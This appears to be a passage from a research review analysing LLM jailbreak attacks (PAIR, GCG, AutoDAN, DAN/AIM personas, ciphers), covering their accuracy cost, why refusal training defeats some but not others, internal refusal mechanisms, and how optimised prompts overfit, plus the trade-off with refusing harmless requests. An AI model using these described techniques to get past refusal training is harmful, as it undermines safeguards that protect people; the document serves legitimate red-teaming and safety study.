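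A tax of 0 means the jailbreak did not reduce accuracy, and a tax of 100% means every answer was wrong. On school-level mathematics, PAIR had a tax of 91% on Llama 3.1 70B. The model normally answered 94% of the questions correctly, so only about 8% of its jailbroken answers were right. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with example conversations, had almost no tax but often failed to get an answer. Across attacks, the tax had no clear relation to the success rate.

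An attack's usefulness depends on both its success rate and its tax. An attack that gets an answer 99% of the time with a 26% tax yields about 73% as many correct answers as the original model (0.99 × 0.74). A simpler attack that works 75% of the time with no tax would yield slightly more correct answers. The 26% figure is the largest tax the team measured on Claude 3.5 Haiku when they reworded mathematics problems to sound dangerous and relied on the model's own refusal training.

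PAIR may lower accuracy by changing the question rather than by weakening the target model. If the attacker model alters a number or drops a condition while inventing a scenario, the target can reason correctly and still give the wrong answer. Nikolić and colleagues tried to prevent this with a version of PAIR that instructed the attacker to change only the context. Whatever the cause, a wrong answer is equally useless to someone seeking harmful information. The experiment included no persona prompt, so we cannot tell from it whether role-play reduces accuracy less than PAIR does.

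The 2025 study found that, for most attacks, the tax stayed similarly high as Llama 3.1 models grew more capable, from 8 to 405 billion parameters. In May 2026, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reported that among newer models, the tax fell as capability rose. Researchers at Anthropic applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and measured accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Nineteen of the jailbreaks encoded the text in some way, and the other nine used role-play, injected instructions or attack strings. The table averages the paper's results over the five question sets.

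| Model | Accuracy without a jailbreak | Average accuracy under the 28 jailbreaks | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 20.4 |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 16.0 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 12.8 |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 9.2 |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 8.9 |
| Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.1 |

Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. Two-thirds of Opus 4.6's loss came from one set of questions, about planning DNA cloning, where its accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. On the other four sets, its accuracy fell by an average of about three percentage points.

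The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because they tested different attacks. All 28 jailbreaks in the later study were templates or encodings that leave the content of the question intact. More capable models can decode messages that weaker ones cannot, so the loss shrinks as capability grows. But even a more capable model cannot restore a detail that PAIR's attacker removed. The later study did not include PAIR, TAP or AutoDAN, and the loss they cause on frontier models remains unmeasured.

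Simple prompts can jailbreak a model without making its answers much less accurate. Jailbreaks based on role-play and injected instructions reduced Haiku 4.5's accuracy considerably, but from Sonnet 4 onwards the paper's representative examples generally reduced accuracy by less than a tenth of its normal level. Automated search can also leave accuracy intact. GCG's suffixes had almost no effect on any of the models, presumably because a model can ignore the nonsense text and still read the question.

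In this study, the more text a jailbreak added to the prompt, the more accuracy the model lost. The rank correlation was 0.69 across all 28 jailbreaks and 0.72 among the nine that used no encoding. How unusual the text was, another aspect of complexity, made no clear difference. A long, elaborate prompt may therefore get past a refusal but score worse than a short one under a judge that checks the answer.

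The questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones, and multiple choice gives some credit for guessing, which can hide a loss in performance. The researchers also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best, as a determined attacker might. A preliminary test used longer biology tasks, in which the model searched for information and delegated work to copies of itself. Nine jailbreaks reduced the scores of an Opus 4.6 variant without refusal training by an average of 40%, with individual losses from 1.7% to 75.6%. This suggests that short exam questions understate how much jailbreaks impair extended work, but the test had only 30 tasks, and adapting the jailbreaks to it took many arbitrary choices.

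## How refusal training changes which attack works

Even with the same budget and judge, an attack can do well on one model and badly on another. In the equal-call test by He and colleagues, PAIR's success rate was more than twice as high on the smaller Llama 3.1 model as on the larger gpt-oss model, while CodeAttack did well on both. The models differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that their refusal training covers some kinds of prompt better than others.

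### Two failures of refusal training

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed the two failures of safety training described earlier, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, and designed attacks to test them. One attack based on competing objectives tells the model to begin its answer with words that a refusal would rarely follow. Another forbids the usual wording of a refusal. Persona prompts such as DAN give the model detailed instructions for playing a character and also tell it to start each answer with a fixed phrase.

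The conflict comes partly from how developers train the model. In simplified form, the method behind GPT-4 maximises

reward − β × (drift from the earlier model) + γ × (fit to ordinary text)

The reward reflects people's preferences, including their preference for refusals, and β and γ set the weights of the other two terms. Those terms pull the model back toward plausible continuations of the text, even during safety training. Wei and colleagues therefore argue that a larger model trained the same way would have the same weakness.

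Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text, including codes and rare languages, than refusal training does.

The competing-objectives explanation predicts that personas, fiction and persuasive reasons will work. The mismatched-generalisation explanation predicts that ciphers, translation and programming templates such as CodeAttack will work. Neither explanation implies that automated search has an advantage of its own. GCG and AutoDAN, for example, exploit competing objectives by searching for text that makes the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing.

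Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods on 32 harmful requests from the developers' own safety tests, and labelled the responses by hand. The success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6% when they replaced the agreeing opening with a neutral greeting, and from 25% to 0% when they reversed the rules against refusal wording. These controls show that the content of the instructions mattered, not just their presence. But the researchers had no access to the internals of GPT-4 or Claude, so their support for the theory is indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the two failures as a hypothesis. The two failures can also overlap, since a layered fictional scene both sets up a conflict and takes an unusual form.

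### Why famous personas stop working

The two failures explain why an attack can work at all, but not why it stops working. A calibration explanation fills that gap. Developers train against the attacks they have seen, and they must also decide how many harmless users they are willing to refuse. Suppose a share *p* of the prompts that look a certain way are harmful. If refusing a harmless one costs *c* and answering a harmful one costs *h*, the model should refuse all prompts of that kind when

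*p* > *c* ÷ (*c* + *h*)

If a harmful answer is nine times as bad as a needless refusal, the threshold is 10%. Almost everyone who pastes in a famous persona wants to get around a refusal, so *p* might be 95%, and the model can refuse the whole group while turning away few harmless users. Perhaps 2% of the people who give a professional reason for a sensitive question mean harm. Refusing all of them would turn away 98 harmless users for every two harmful requests it stopped. For a request about mass-casualty weapons, *h* may be so high that even 2% is above the threshold.

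On this account, famous personas should fail first, and prompts that resemble legitimate requests should keep working longer, whether a person or PAIR wrote them. The results for AIM fit this prediction. In tests by Wei and colleagues, it succeeded on 97% of requests against GPT-3.5, 75% against GPT-4 and none against Claude v1.3. On a second set of 317 requests, it succeeded on 86% against GPT-4 and again on none against Claude. Of the three other popular personas, two never succeeded against Claude and one succeeded on 9% of requests. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play. Claude also refused a harmless test question when these personas were used to ask it, as one would expect if it had learned to reject the personas themselves.

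That training did not make Claude safe in general. For every request, at least one of the attacks in the study succeeded. Some of these attacks combined several techniques. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) proposes that such combinations can get past training that stops each technique separately. The 2023 data support the idea. Three techniques used alone against Claude succeeded on 0%, 16% and 38% of requests, so trying each one separately could have succeeded on at most 54%. A prompt that combined all three succeeded on 66%.

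Training against one persona may not even cover its close relatives. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tried 35 attack methods on five open models:

| Target | Median ASR of the 35 methods | Most successful method | Its ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 4% | Request for an encyclopedia-style article | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | "Developer mode" persona | 40% |
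| Llama 3.2 3B | 2% | Prescribed opening | 14% |
| Ministral 8B | 26% | AIM persona | Over 90% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10% | Prescribed opening | Over 60% |

Kirch and colleagues describe Ministral as lacking explicit safety fine-tuning, which would explain why AIM still worked there. The Llama 3.1 result is harder to explain, because a well-known persona from 2023 was the best of 35 methods on a model released in 2024, although Chu and colleagues had found that AIM never succeeded on Llama 3.1. Being well known therefore doesn't guarantee that a persona will fail. Developers have to include it, or something the model treats as similar, in the training.

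### Known jailbreaks in OpenAI's own tests

OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, show how a developer changes its tests as known attacks stop working. To test GPT-5.2, OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into requests that its policies disallow. According to its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the full set of examples was "highly saturated", so OpenAI first removed those on which every model, including the older GPT-4o, was consistently safe. The faster version, GPT-5.2 Instant, did worse than its predecessor, partly because of grading errors and partly because of a real decline on some requests about illicit activity.

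Models that scored well on known jailbreaks could still be vulnerable to new ones. GPT-5 scored about as well as o3 and GPT-4o on a set of known jailbreaks, but several groups of researchers reported jailbreaking it, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*. Before launching GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced the test with conversations in which the attacker adapts to the model's answers, according to the company's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

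For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and it reproduces, mitigates and retests those that people report. The calibration explanation depends on this process, and automated search now supplies many of the known attacks.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the most useful tests of whether refusal training extends beyond known attacks. The first test used a fixed set of prompts that attacker models had written to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Half came from an attacker whose prompts OpenAI had not used in training. The second test used adaptive attackers, also kept out of training, and counted the model as safe only if it resisted every attempt within the budget. This measure is the reverse of ASR(*K*), which counts an attack as successful if any of *K* attempts succeeds.

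Astra refused most of the fixed prompts and improved on earlier models against the adaptive attackers. The comparison on the fixed set exaggerates its progress, because those prompts were designed to beat the earlier models. The adaptive test does not have this bias, and its result is evidence that refusal training can generalise to attacks the developer has not used.

These cards support the claim that known jailbreaks become less effective. They don't compare personas with ordinary framing, so they can't show which one OpenAI's training weakened more.

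### The cost in refused harmless requests

Ordinary framing gives a jailbreak some protection because developers can't block every suspicious framing without also blocking some harmless requests. Weng, He and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off on eight open models in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*. They added different reminders to three groups of prompts: jailbreaks that had worked, ordinary harmless requests, and harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused.

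| Treatment | Jailbreaks that still worked | Ordinary harmless requests refused | Previously refused harmless requests still refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 96% | 0% | 89% |
| Reminder to be helpful | 68% | 0% | 60% |
| Reminder to be safe | 30% | 2.9% | 85% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate filter | 27% | 1.1% | 93% |
| Reminder chosen from the model's internal signals | 35% | 0.1% | 56% |

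The first row is a poor baseline because the team selected jailbreaks that had already worked, so almost any change to the prompt could make some of them fail. Even the reminder to be helpful cut their success rate by 28 points. Comparing the two reminders avoids most of this problem. The jailbreak success rate was 38 points lower with the safety reminder than with the helpfulness reminder, but the refusal rate for harmless requests was 25 points higher.

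The last row beats the helpfulness reminder on both jailbreaks and previously refused requests, so a model with better information about a request can reduce both errors. OpenAI reports that Astra likewise handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refused fewer harmless ones. Developers therefore face a trade-off between the two errors at any given ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but better training can relax it.

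The trade-off between blocking harmful requests and answering legitimate ones remains, however. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, including requests with both harmful and legitimate uses. In the formula above, a flag raises *p*, so the model should refuse some requests from flagged users that it should answer for most people. Applying the stricter refusals to everyone would block more legitimate requests.

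### Whether elaborate prompts look suspicious

A rival claim is that models refuse elaborate prompts because the elaboration looks suspicious. Some results are consistent with this. In the MLCommons benchmark, three large models gave fewer unsafe responses to requests that used a jailbreak than to plain ones, and Llama 3.1 answered many plain questions that it refused when they were placed in the AIM jailbreak prompt.

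He and colleagues tested their multi-part attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with and without the part that makes the request look like code. Without that part, the success rate rose from 46% to 57%, and the share of calls blocked by the service's content filter fell from 40.4% to 15.1%. With only 100 requests, the rise in success could be due to chance, but the drop in blocking is much clearer because each filter rate comes from more than 1,000 calls. He and colleagues offer sensitivity to code-like prompts as a hypothesis. The blocking happened in the serving interface, so it may tell us little about Claude's own refusal training.

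The same experiment also counts against the rival claim that elaboration in itself makes a model more likely to refuse. Removing random character changes also simplified the prompt, yet success on Claude fell to 38%. Removing the code-like part lowered the success rate on GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the rival claim were true, each simplification should have helped the attack.

The 2023 results are clearer. On GPT-4, none of the three techniques in the basic combination had a success rate above 34% alone, but together they reached 56%. Adding a fourth technique raised that to 69%, and a still more elaborate version reached 94%. Success depended on where the text was placed as well as how elaborate it was. One persona failed on every request as a user message but succeeded on 53% in the system prompt, which the operator of a service normally controls.

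Familiarity explains more of this evidence than complexity does. AIM is long and famous, while the combined prompts were new and at least as complex. A developer can train a model to recognise a particular text or format without making it wary of every complicated request, and few companies would want that wariness.

Uniform refusals may also weaken search by giving it less useful feedback. AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate was 92% on the smaller Llama 3.1 model and 16% on the larger gpt-oss model. He et al. suggest that gpt-oss refuses in such similar terms that the attacker learns little from each failure. This would not affect fixed templates, and CodeAttack, which uses one, did hold up well. But the success rate of repeated sampling, which uses no feedback, also fell from 96% to 71%. Part of the difference must therefore come from something else, such as gpt-oss being harder to jailbreak with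 any readable version of the request.

### The capability threshold

An attack can also fail because the model doesn't understand it. The success rate of a single attempt is roughly

ASR = P(model understands the prompt) × P(model complies, given that it understands)

Refusal training is meant to reduce the second factor. A weak model can have a low success rate because of the first.

Wei and colleagues labelled unclear responses, including off-topic ones, separately from refusals, so they could distinguish a model that refused a request from one that failed to understand it. When they encoded requests in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, 91% of GPT-3.5's responses were unclear and 3% were harmful. GPT-4 gave no unclear responses, and 34% of its responses were harmful. GPT-3.5 also failed on a harmless question in the same encoding, so it appeared safe because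 it could not read the prompt.

Which attack looks stronger can depend on whether the model tested can follow complex prompts. On GPT-3.5, the persona prompt AIM succeeded on 97% of requests, while the combined prompts did not work because they were too complex for the model to follow. On GPT-4, the most elaborate combination succeeded on 94% of requests, compared with 75% for AIM.

It also affects comparisons on a single model. GPT-4 gave harmful responses to 16% of requests in ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, about half the rate for Base64. But 62% of its ROT13 responses were unclear. Of the clear responses, 42% were harmful, compared with 34% for Base64. Only 12 ROT13 responses were clear, so the difference means little, but there is no evidence here that GPT-4 was safer when it understood the cipher.

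As models improve, they can follow more encodings and layered instructions, so developers have more kinds of prompt to guard against. Wei and colleagues therefore argue that safety mechanisms must be as capable as the model they protect; a filter cannot flag a message it cannot decode. Persona prompts use plain language and require much less of the model, so they become little more effective as models improve.

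### Evidence from inside the model

Besides measuring success rates, researchers can examine how a prompt affects the model's internal values before it answers. Kirch and colleagues collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts covering their 35 methods and 300 harmful requests. They trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict whether each attempt would succeed from the model's internal values at the last token of the prompt. Half the examples were successes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

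The probes' accuracy on attack types they had seen in training was above 80% for three of the models and at least 70% for Gemma and Qwen. To test the probes on new types, the team took the ten most successful attacks and left each one out of training in turn. Average accuracy on the missing attack ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and the kind of probe. It was highest for Ministral, and every average for the other four models was below 65%.

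This suggests that different attacks succeed through partly different internal features, so a defence built around one attack may not stop another. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge, however, that their probes may have been too simple to find a shared feature. The features they did find affect whether the model complies. Shifting the model's internal values in the direction that the best kind of probe associated with jailbreak success raised compliance with plain harmful requests from 21% to 41%, and shifting them the other way lowered it to about 5%.

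Weng and colleagues looked at where the process of refusing breaks down. Each layer of a language model has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes each position. The team measured harm recognition by how well a probe on the attention module's output could separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. They measured support for refusal from the scores *z* that an internal state gives to particular words:

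refusal evidence = log(sum of *e*^*z* over refusing words) − log(sum of *e*^*z* over complying words)

The amount by which an MLP raises this figure is its contribution to refusing.

The researchers compared 18 models before and after post-training, the stage that includes refusal training. The models could already distinguish harmful prompts, and post-training did not consistently improve this ability. But it strengthened the MLPs' contribution to refusing harmful prompts in all 18 models. So the training mainly taught the models to act on a distinction they could already make.

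Jailbreaks disrupted this process at different points. On three models, ReNeLLM's prompts produced weak refusal and the weakest recognition of harm, and they succeeded most often. PAIR and AutoDAN prompts weakened recognition less but still produced weak refusal, and they often succeeded. GCG prompts produced almost as much support for refusal as plain harmful requests, and succeeded less often.

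The pattern resembles the two failures Wei and colleagues describe. ReNeLLM seems to hide the harm, which fits mismatched generalisation. PAIR and AutoDAN seem to leave the harm partly visible and weaken the model's response to it, which fits competing objectives. PAIR and AutoDAN use very different algorithms, so their similar profile suggests that the kind of text matters more than the method that found it. AutoDAN's prompts are derived from DAN, so they are the closest of the four to a persona.

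These profiles are group averages, however, so they do not prove that weak refusal caused each jailbreak. PAIR can also soften a request while rewriting it, which would reduce both signals even if the training had not failed.

The timing of refusal helps explain why so many attacks target the opening of the answer. In six models that reason before answering, the MLPs contributed little to refusal during the reasoning but a great deal just before the first word of the answer. A prompt that determines the opening words acts at the point where the model would otherwise refuse.

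### Untested predictions

The calibration explanation's best-supported prediction is that famous personas lose their effect when developers train against them. The evidence that ordinary framing lasts longer is mixed. PAIR and Takemoto's plain rewording both outlasted hand-written templates as OpenAI updated GPT-3.5. But Meincke and colleagues found that persuasion had a smaller effect on newer models than on GPT-4o mini, although the requests differed.

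None of these studies compared a famous persona with a new one of similar length and structure. If the calibration explanation is right, the new persona should do much better on a model trained against the famous one. If elaborateness itself triggers refusals, both should fail. This experiment would take few resources and would separate the two explanations better than any existing comparison.

No one in this literature has measured how often blocking a particular framing makes a model refuse harmless requests that use it. That would require testing the model before and after training against the framing, on harmful and harmless requests that give the same professional reason or fictional setting. OpenAI's results for Astra show that a model can both answer fewer harmful requests and refuse fewer harmless ones when the requests are difficult, but they don't show what happens to harmless users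 of a framing that attackers have adopted.

PAIR's prompts have kept working partly because developers had not seen them, but OpenAI now trains its models on attacks written by its own automated attackers. If that training covers the kinds of prose PAIR tends to produce, automated search should lose some of its lead over persona prompts. Testing this prediction would require running both against the same model before and after the training.

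## Whether optimised prompts overfit

Search may also do worse than expected because its prompts overfit. A search attack keeps whatever raises its score, but the score is only a proxy for a harmful answer. A prompt overfits when it works only with the model, opening phrase, judge or request used to find it. Searches that exploit their judge can produce such prompts. An overfitted prompt can also depend on its exact wording and fail when paraphrased. Persona prompts seem less prone to overfitting because they use the same text for every request.

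### The opening phrase

GCG and AutoDAN both look for a prompt that makes an agreeing first sentence likely. The attacker wants a harmful answer, whose probability also depends on what the model writes next:

P(harmful answer) = P(opening) × P(harmful | opening) + P(no opening) × P(harmful | no opening)

The search raises P(opening) without accounting for the other factors. If a suffix makes the opening 60% likely but only one in 20 responses that begin this way is harmful, the first term is 3%. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) report in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* that a GCG suffix gave Gemma 1.1 7B, a small Google model, a better than 60% chance of starting with the agreeing phrase, but the model completed the response harmlessly.

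In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. They ran 800 GCG attacks on Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, and labelled every response by hand, counting it as a success only if it was complete, on topic and realistic. Roughly 90% of the attacks failed on each model. Llama 2 mostly refused outright, while Gemma 2 rarely refused and usually gave an incomplete or unfaithful answer. In one example, a model agreed to explain how to plant a bomb on a plane and then gave gardening advice. Three widely used judges, including StrongREJECT, counted that response as a success.

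As GCG's score improved, the models refused less often, but incomplete and off-topic answers replaced the refusals and the failure rate stayed above 80%. Zhu and colleagues then wrote the agreeing phrase into the start of the model's response themselves, which gives the best score the search could reach. The success rate was still not much higher, so a stronger search with the same target phrase would have gained little.

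The choice of target phrase also matters. Hua and Wei (2025), in *Self-Instruct Few-Shot Jailbreaking*, ran GCG against Llama 2 on 50 AdvBench requests and sampled 16 responses to each. With the usual "Sure, here's" opening as the target, 42% of requests produced at least one harmful response, and 16.1% of all responses were harmful. With the single word "Hypothetically" as the target, these rates fell to 20% and 6.5%. Among requests that produced any harmful response, the share of responses that were harmful was similar for both targets (38% and 33%), so the new target mainly reduced the number of requests on which GCG worked.

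This evidence of overfitting is indirect, because GCG ran a new search from the start for the new phrase. The result shows that GCG's success rate depends heavily on the target phrase the researcher picks. The size of the drop is uncertain because the test used only 50 requests.

A better target can raise the success rate just as sharply. Llama 3 tends to begin its answers with "Here", not "Sure". When Zhu and colleagues chose openings that suited each model and tended to lead to full answers, GCG's success rate on Llama 3 rose from 16% to 70%. Geisler and colleagues had a judge score whole responses instead of relying on a fixed phrase, which roughly doubled GCG's success rate on Llama 2 and Llama 3. On a version of Llama 3 defended by circuit breaking, the rate rose from 2% to 50%.

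Much of this overfitting therefore comes from the target phrase, not the search, and GCG's low scores in older comparisons may understate what a gradient search can do. The problem may also have grown, since Zhu and colleagues suspect that developers trained newer models to recover after starting with the familiar phrases. PAIR avoids this kind of overfitting because it doesn't aim for an opening phrase, although it depends on its judge.

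### The wording

Liu and colleagues tested whether attacks still work after rewording. For 100 AdvBench requests, they had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each prompt before passing it to Vicuna-7B. GCG's success rate fell from 97% to 6%, and AutoDAN's from 97% to 68%.

The paraphraser usually discarded GCG's suffix because it was garbled text. The 6% is therefore close to a success rate for the request alone, and is weak evidence of how a slightly altered suffix would perform. AutoDAN's prompts are ordinary prose, so a paraphrase preserved their meaning and most of their effect. Their success rate still fell by 29 percentage points, which suggests that part of their success depended on the exact words.

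The test used Vicuna-7B, an old model with light safety training. It also relied on phrase matching, which would count a harmless answer as a jailbreak, and a paraphrase can soften a request enough to get one. Liu and colleagues did not paraphrase the hand-written DAN prompt, so we don't know whether a persona prompt's success rate would have fallen less than AutoDAN's.

PAIR's prompts are also readable, but they can still depend on details of the text. When Chao, Robey and colleagues tested them against SmoothLLM's random alterations on GPT-3.5, PAIR's success rate fell from 51% to 10% and GCG's from 57% to zero. Some loss was likely for any attack, because the researchers used prompts that had already worked and a change could hardly improve them. But PAIR's loss is large enough to suggest that readable prompts are not immune to small changes.

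### The model

A prompt found on one model may fail on another. Chao, Robey and colleagues tested this by sending other models the PAIR prompts that had worked on GPT-4 or Vicuna. They did the same with GCG prompts from Vicuna.

| New target | PAIR run directly on it | PAIR prompts from GPT-4 | PAIR prompts from Vicuna | GCG prompts from Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88% | 71% | – | – |
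| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 65% | 52% | 57% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | – | 27% | 4% |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 44% | 25% | 4% |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Claude-1 | 3% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

The direct and transferred rates are not strictly comparable, because the direct rates are shares of all 100 requests, while the transferred rates are shares of the prompts that had worked on the source model. PAIR succeeded on 48 requests against GPT-4, and 65% of those prompts, about 31, also worked on GPT-3.5. That percentage is higher than the 51% PAIR achieved when it attacked GPT-3.5 directly, but it represents fewer successful requests.

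By the same conversion, the 88 prompts that succeeded against Vicuna worked on about 46 requests against GPT-3.5, compared with 51 for a direct attack. They worked on about 24 against GPT-4, compared with 48, and about 22 against Gemini, compared with 73. PAIR's prompts therefore lost very little effectiveness on GPT-3.5. They lost more on GPT-4 and Gemini, partly because a transferred prompt had only one attempt per request, while a direct attack could make up to 90 calls.

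Chao, Robey and colleagues think that PAIR's prompts transfer because they work through meaning, and so exploit weaknesses shared by models trained on similar data. GCG's success rate of 4% on both GPT-4 and Gemini fits this explanation, but its 57% on GPT-3.5 does not, since that is slightly higher than PAIR's 52%. One possible reason is that Vicuna's developers trained it on users' shared ChatGPT conversations, so it may resemble GPT-3.5 more than the other models do.

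*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports that, across 20 open models and 33 attacks, jailbreaks transferred more often between models that represented harmless prompts in similar ways. To test whether similarity was the cause, the researchers trained one model on another's answers to harmless requests. The largest increase in the similarity score between the two models was from 0.28 to 0.42. Prompts that worked on the trained model then succeeded more often on the model it had learned from. Transfer therefore depends on the pair of models as well as on the method that found the prompt.

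A jailbreak's strength on its source model also predicted transfer, with stronger jailbreaks tending to transfer better. If overfitting were the main influence, the opposite might be expected. However, this finding compares different jailbreaks, so it does not show what happens when a search keeps refining one prompt on one model.

Persona-style prompts transferred far more often than ciphers in the same study. The researchers argue that natural-language prompts exploit representations that models share, while ciphers depend on the quirks of particular models. A simpler explanation is that some models can't decode the ciphers. Either way, the finding is evidence that personas transfer better than other fixed transformations, but not that they transfer better than the prompts PAIR writes.

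AutoDAN falls between GCG and PAIR. The table gives success rates from Liu and colleagues for prompts found on Vicuna-7B and sent to two other models. They measured success by phrase matching on all 520 AdvBench requests.

| New target | DAN prompt | AutoDAN, transferred | AutoDAN, run directly | GCG, transferred | GCG, run directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guanaco-7B | 36% | 71% | 98% | 12% | 98% |
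| Llama 2-7B-Chat | 2% | 6% | 61% | 3% | 45% |

On Guanaco, AutoDAN's transferred prompts kept most of their effect and did about twice as well as DAN, while GCG's did worse than DAN. On Llama 2, transferred prompts from both searches almost always failed. A new AutoDAN search on Llama 2 reached 61% success, so most of the success there depended on optimising against that model. AutoDAN's prompts also succeeded less than 1% of the time on a June 2023 version of GPT-4. PAIR's 27% on GPT-4 was measured on a later version with a different judge, so the two figures can't be used to measure how much better PAIR transfers.

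GCG results on more recent models are similar. Ehghaghi and colleagues report that suffixes found on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, succeeded 99% of the time on that model and 15% of the time on Qwen3-8B, although one passage of their paper names a different source model. Part of the drop comes from the harder target, since GCG succeeded only 36% of the time when it attacked the smaller Qwen3-4B directly. The success rate of transferred suffixes rose over the first few search steps and then levelled off, so a longer search on the small model seemed unlikely to help. However, the team stopped at ten steps, so the plateau may not hold for a search of the usual 500.

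### The request

GCG and AutoDAN normally run a separate search for each request, while the same template is used for every request. When Liu and colleagues reused each optimised prompt on the next 20 requests, AutoDAN's prompts still beat the DAN template by a wide margin, but GCG's suffixes did not.

| Target | DAN prompt | GCG suffix, its own request | GCG suffix, the next 20 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
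| Vicuna-7B | 34% | 97% | 31% |
| Guanaco-7B | 36% | 98% | 35% |
| Llama 2-7B-Chat | 2% | 45% | 13% |

On Vicuna and Guanaco, a suffix from a search of up to 1,000 steps worked no better on a new request than a persona prompt copied from the internet. AdvBench contains near-duplicate requests, so the suffix's success rate on requests that differ more may be even lower.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied this at a much larger scale in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. For each of four open models, they ran GCG 100 times on each of the 100 JailbreakBench requests, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model, and tried every suffix on the other 99 requests. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but succeeded on others, which is hard to explain if each suffix fits only its own request.

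To find out what made a suffix carry over, the team used the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average internal state on harmful prompts and its average state on harmless ones. They measured how far each suffix moved the model away from refusing:

push = **a** · **v** − **a**′ · **v**

Here **v** is the refusal direction, **a** is the model's internal state after reading the request alone, and **a**′ is its state after reading the request with the suffix. The dot product of a state with **v** measures how strongly that state points toward refusal.

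A larger push made transfer more likely on all four models. With the other measured features at their averages, an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen2.5-3B (*e*^3.05) and about 3 on Llama 3.2 1B (*e*^1.06). Similarity in meaning between the old and new requests mattered much less, explaining under 5% of the variation on every model. A suffix that transfers therefore seems to weaken refusal in general, not only for requests on the same topic.

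Such suffixes are rare on some models. In a separate test on Llama 3.2, Ball and colleagues used 20 requests that the model had not answered when asked plainly. Only 1.4% of suffix-request pairs succeeded. When they changed the search to favour suffixes with a larger push, the rate rose to 2.1%, which is modest evidence that the push helps cause transfer. An earlier study, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), produced 100 suffixes for 100 different requests and picked one that worked well across a wide range of harmful prompts on a small Qwen model. The study reports difficulty finding suffixes that worked across both requests and models.

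An attacker who finds one of these rare suffixes can reuse it as a template, like a persona prompt, with one target call per request. PAIR's prompts are harder to reuse because the attacker model usually works the request into the scenario, so a new request needs a new prompt.

### Personas written for older models

Persona prompts can overfit too. People try different wordings on the models available at the time and share the ones that work, which is a slow manual search. The success rates vary just as widely between models. The ten popular templates that Chao, Robey and colleagues tested averaged 56% on Vicuna and 0% on Llama 2.

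DAN, a human-written prompt, did badly even on the kind of model it was written for. When Liu and colleagues tried it on a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the model family behind the early ChatGPT, it succeeded on 0.4% of requests under phrase matching and 4% under a GPT-4 judge. AutoDAN's optimised prompts, which started from DAN and evolved on Llama 2, transferred far better, reaching 66% and 73% on the same version without further search.

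Defences may explain that result as much as overfitting does. OpenAI could have trained GPT-3.5 to refuse DAN, while AutoDAN's variants were new to it. The two causes are hard to separate because both make an old prompt fail on a newer model. Researchers could reduce the problem by saving unpublished personas and PAIR prompts on the same day and trying both on later models. Developers could not have trained on either set, so a difference in how fast their success rates fell would be better evidence of overfitting.

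However, an attacker does not have to keep using old prompts. PAIR needs only the target's responses, so an attacker can rerun it on each new model with little effort. Revising a persona by hand for a new model is also possible but takes more work. An attacker can rerun GCG and the original AutoDAN only with access to the model's internal values. Attacking a closed model with these methods means reusing prompts optimised on other models, so overfitting limits them most there.

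Overfitting therefore best explains GCG's weaknesses. Its suffixes depend on a fixed opening phrase, are lost when the prompt is paraphrased, often fail on other models and do no better than DAN on new requests to Vicuna. Overfitting partly explains AutoDAN's weaknesses. AutoDAN's prompts aim for the same kind of opening and mostly failed when moved to Llama 2, but they survived paraphrase and new requests fairly well. Overfitting explains PAIR's weaknesses least. In the equal-call tests where PAIR did worse than repeated sampling or programming templates, it searched on the target model itself and wrote a new prompt for each request, so poor transfer to another model or request cannot have been the cause.
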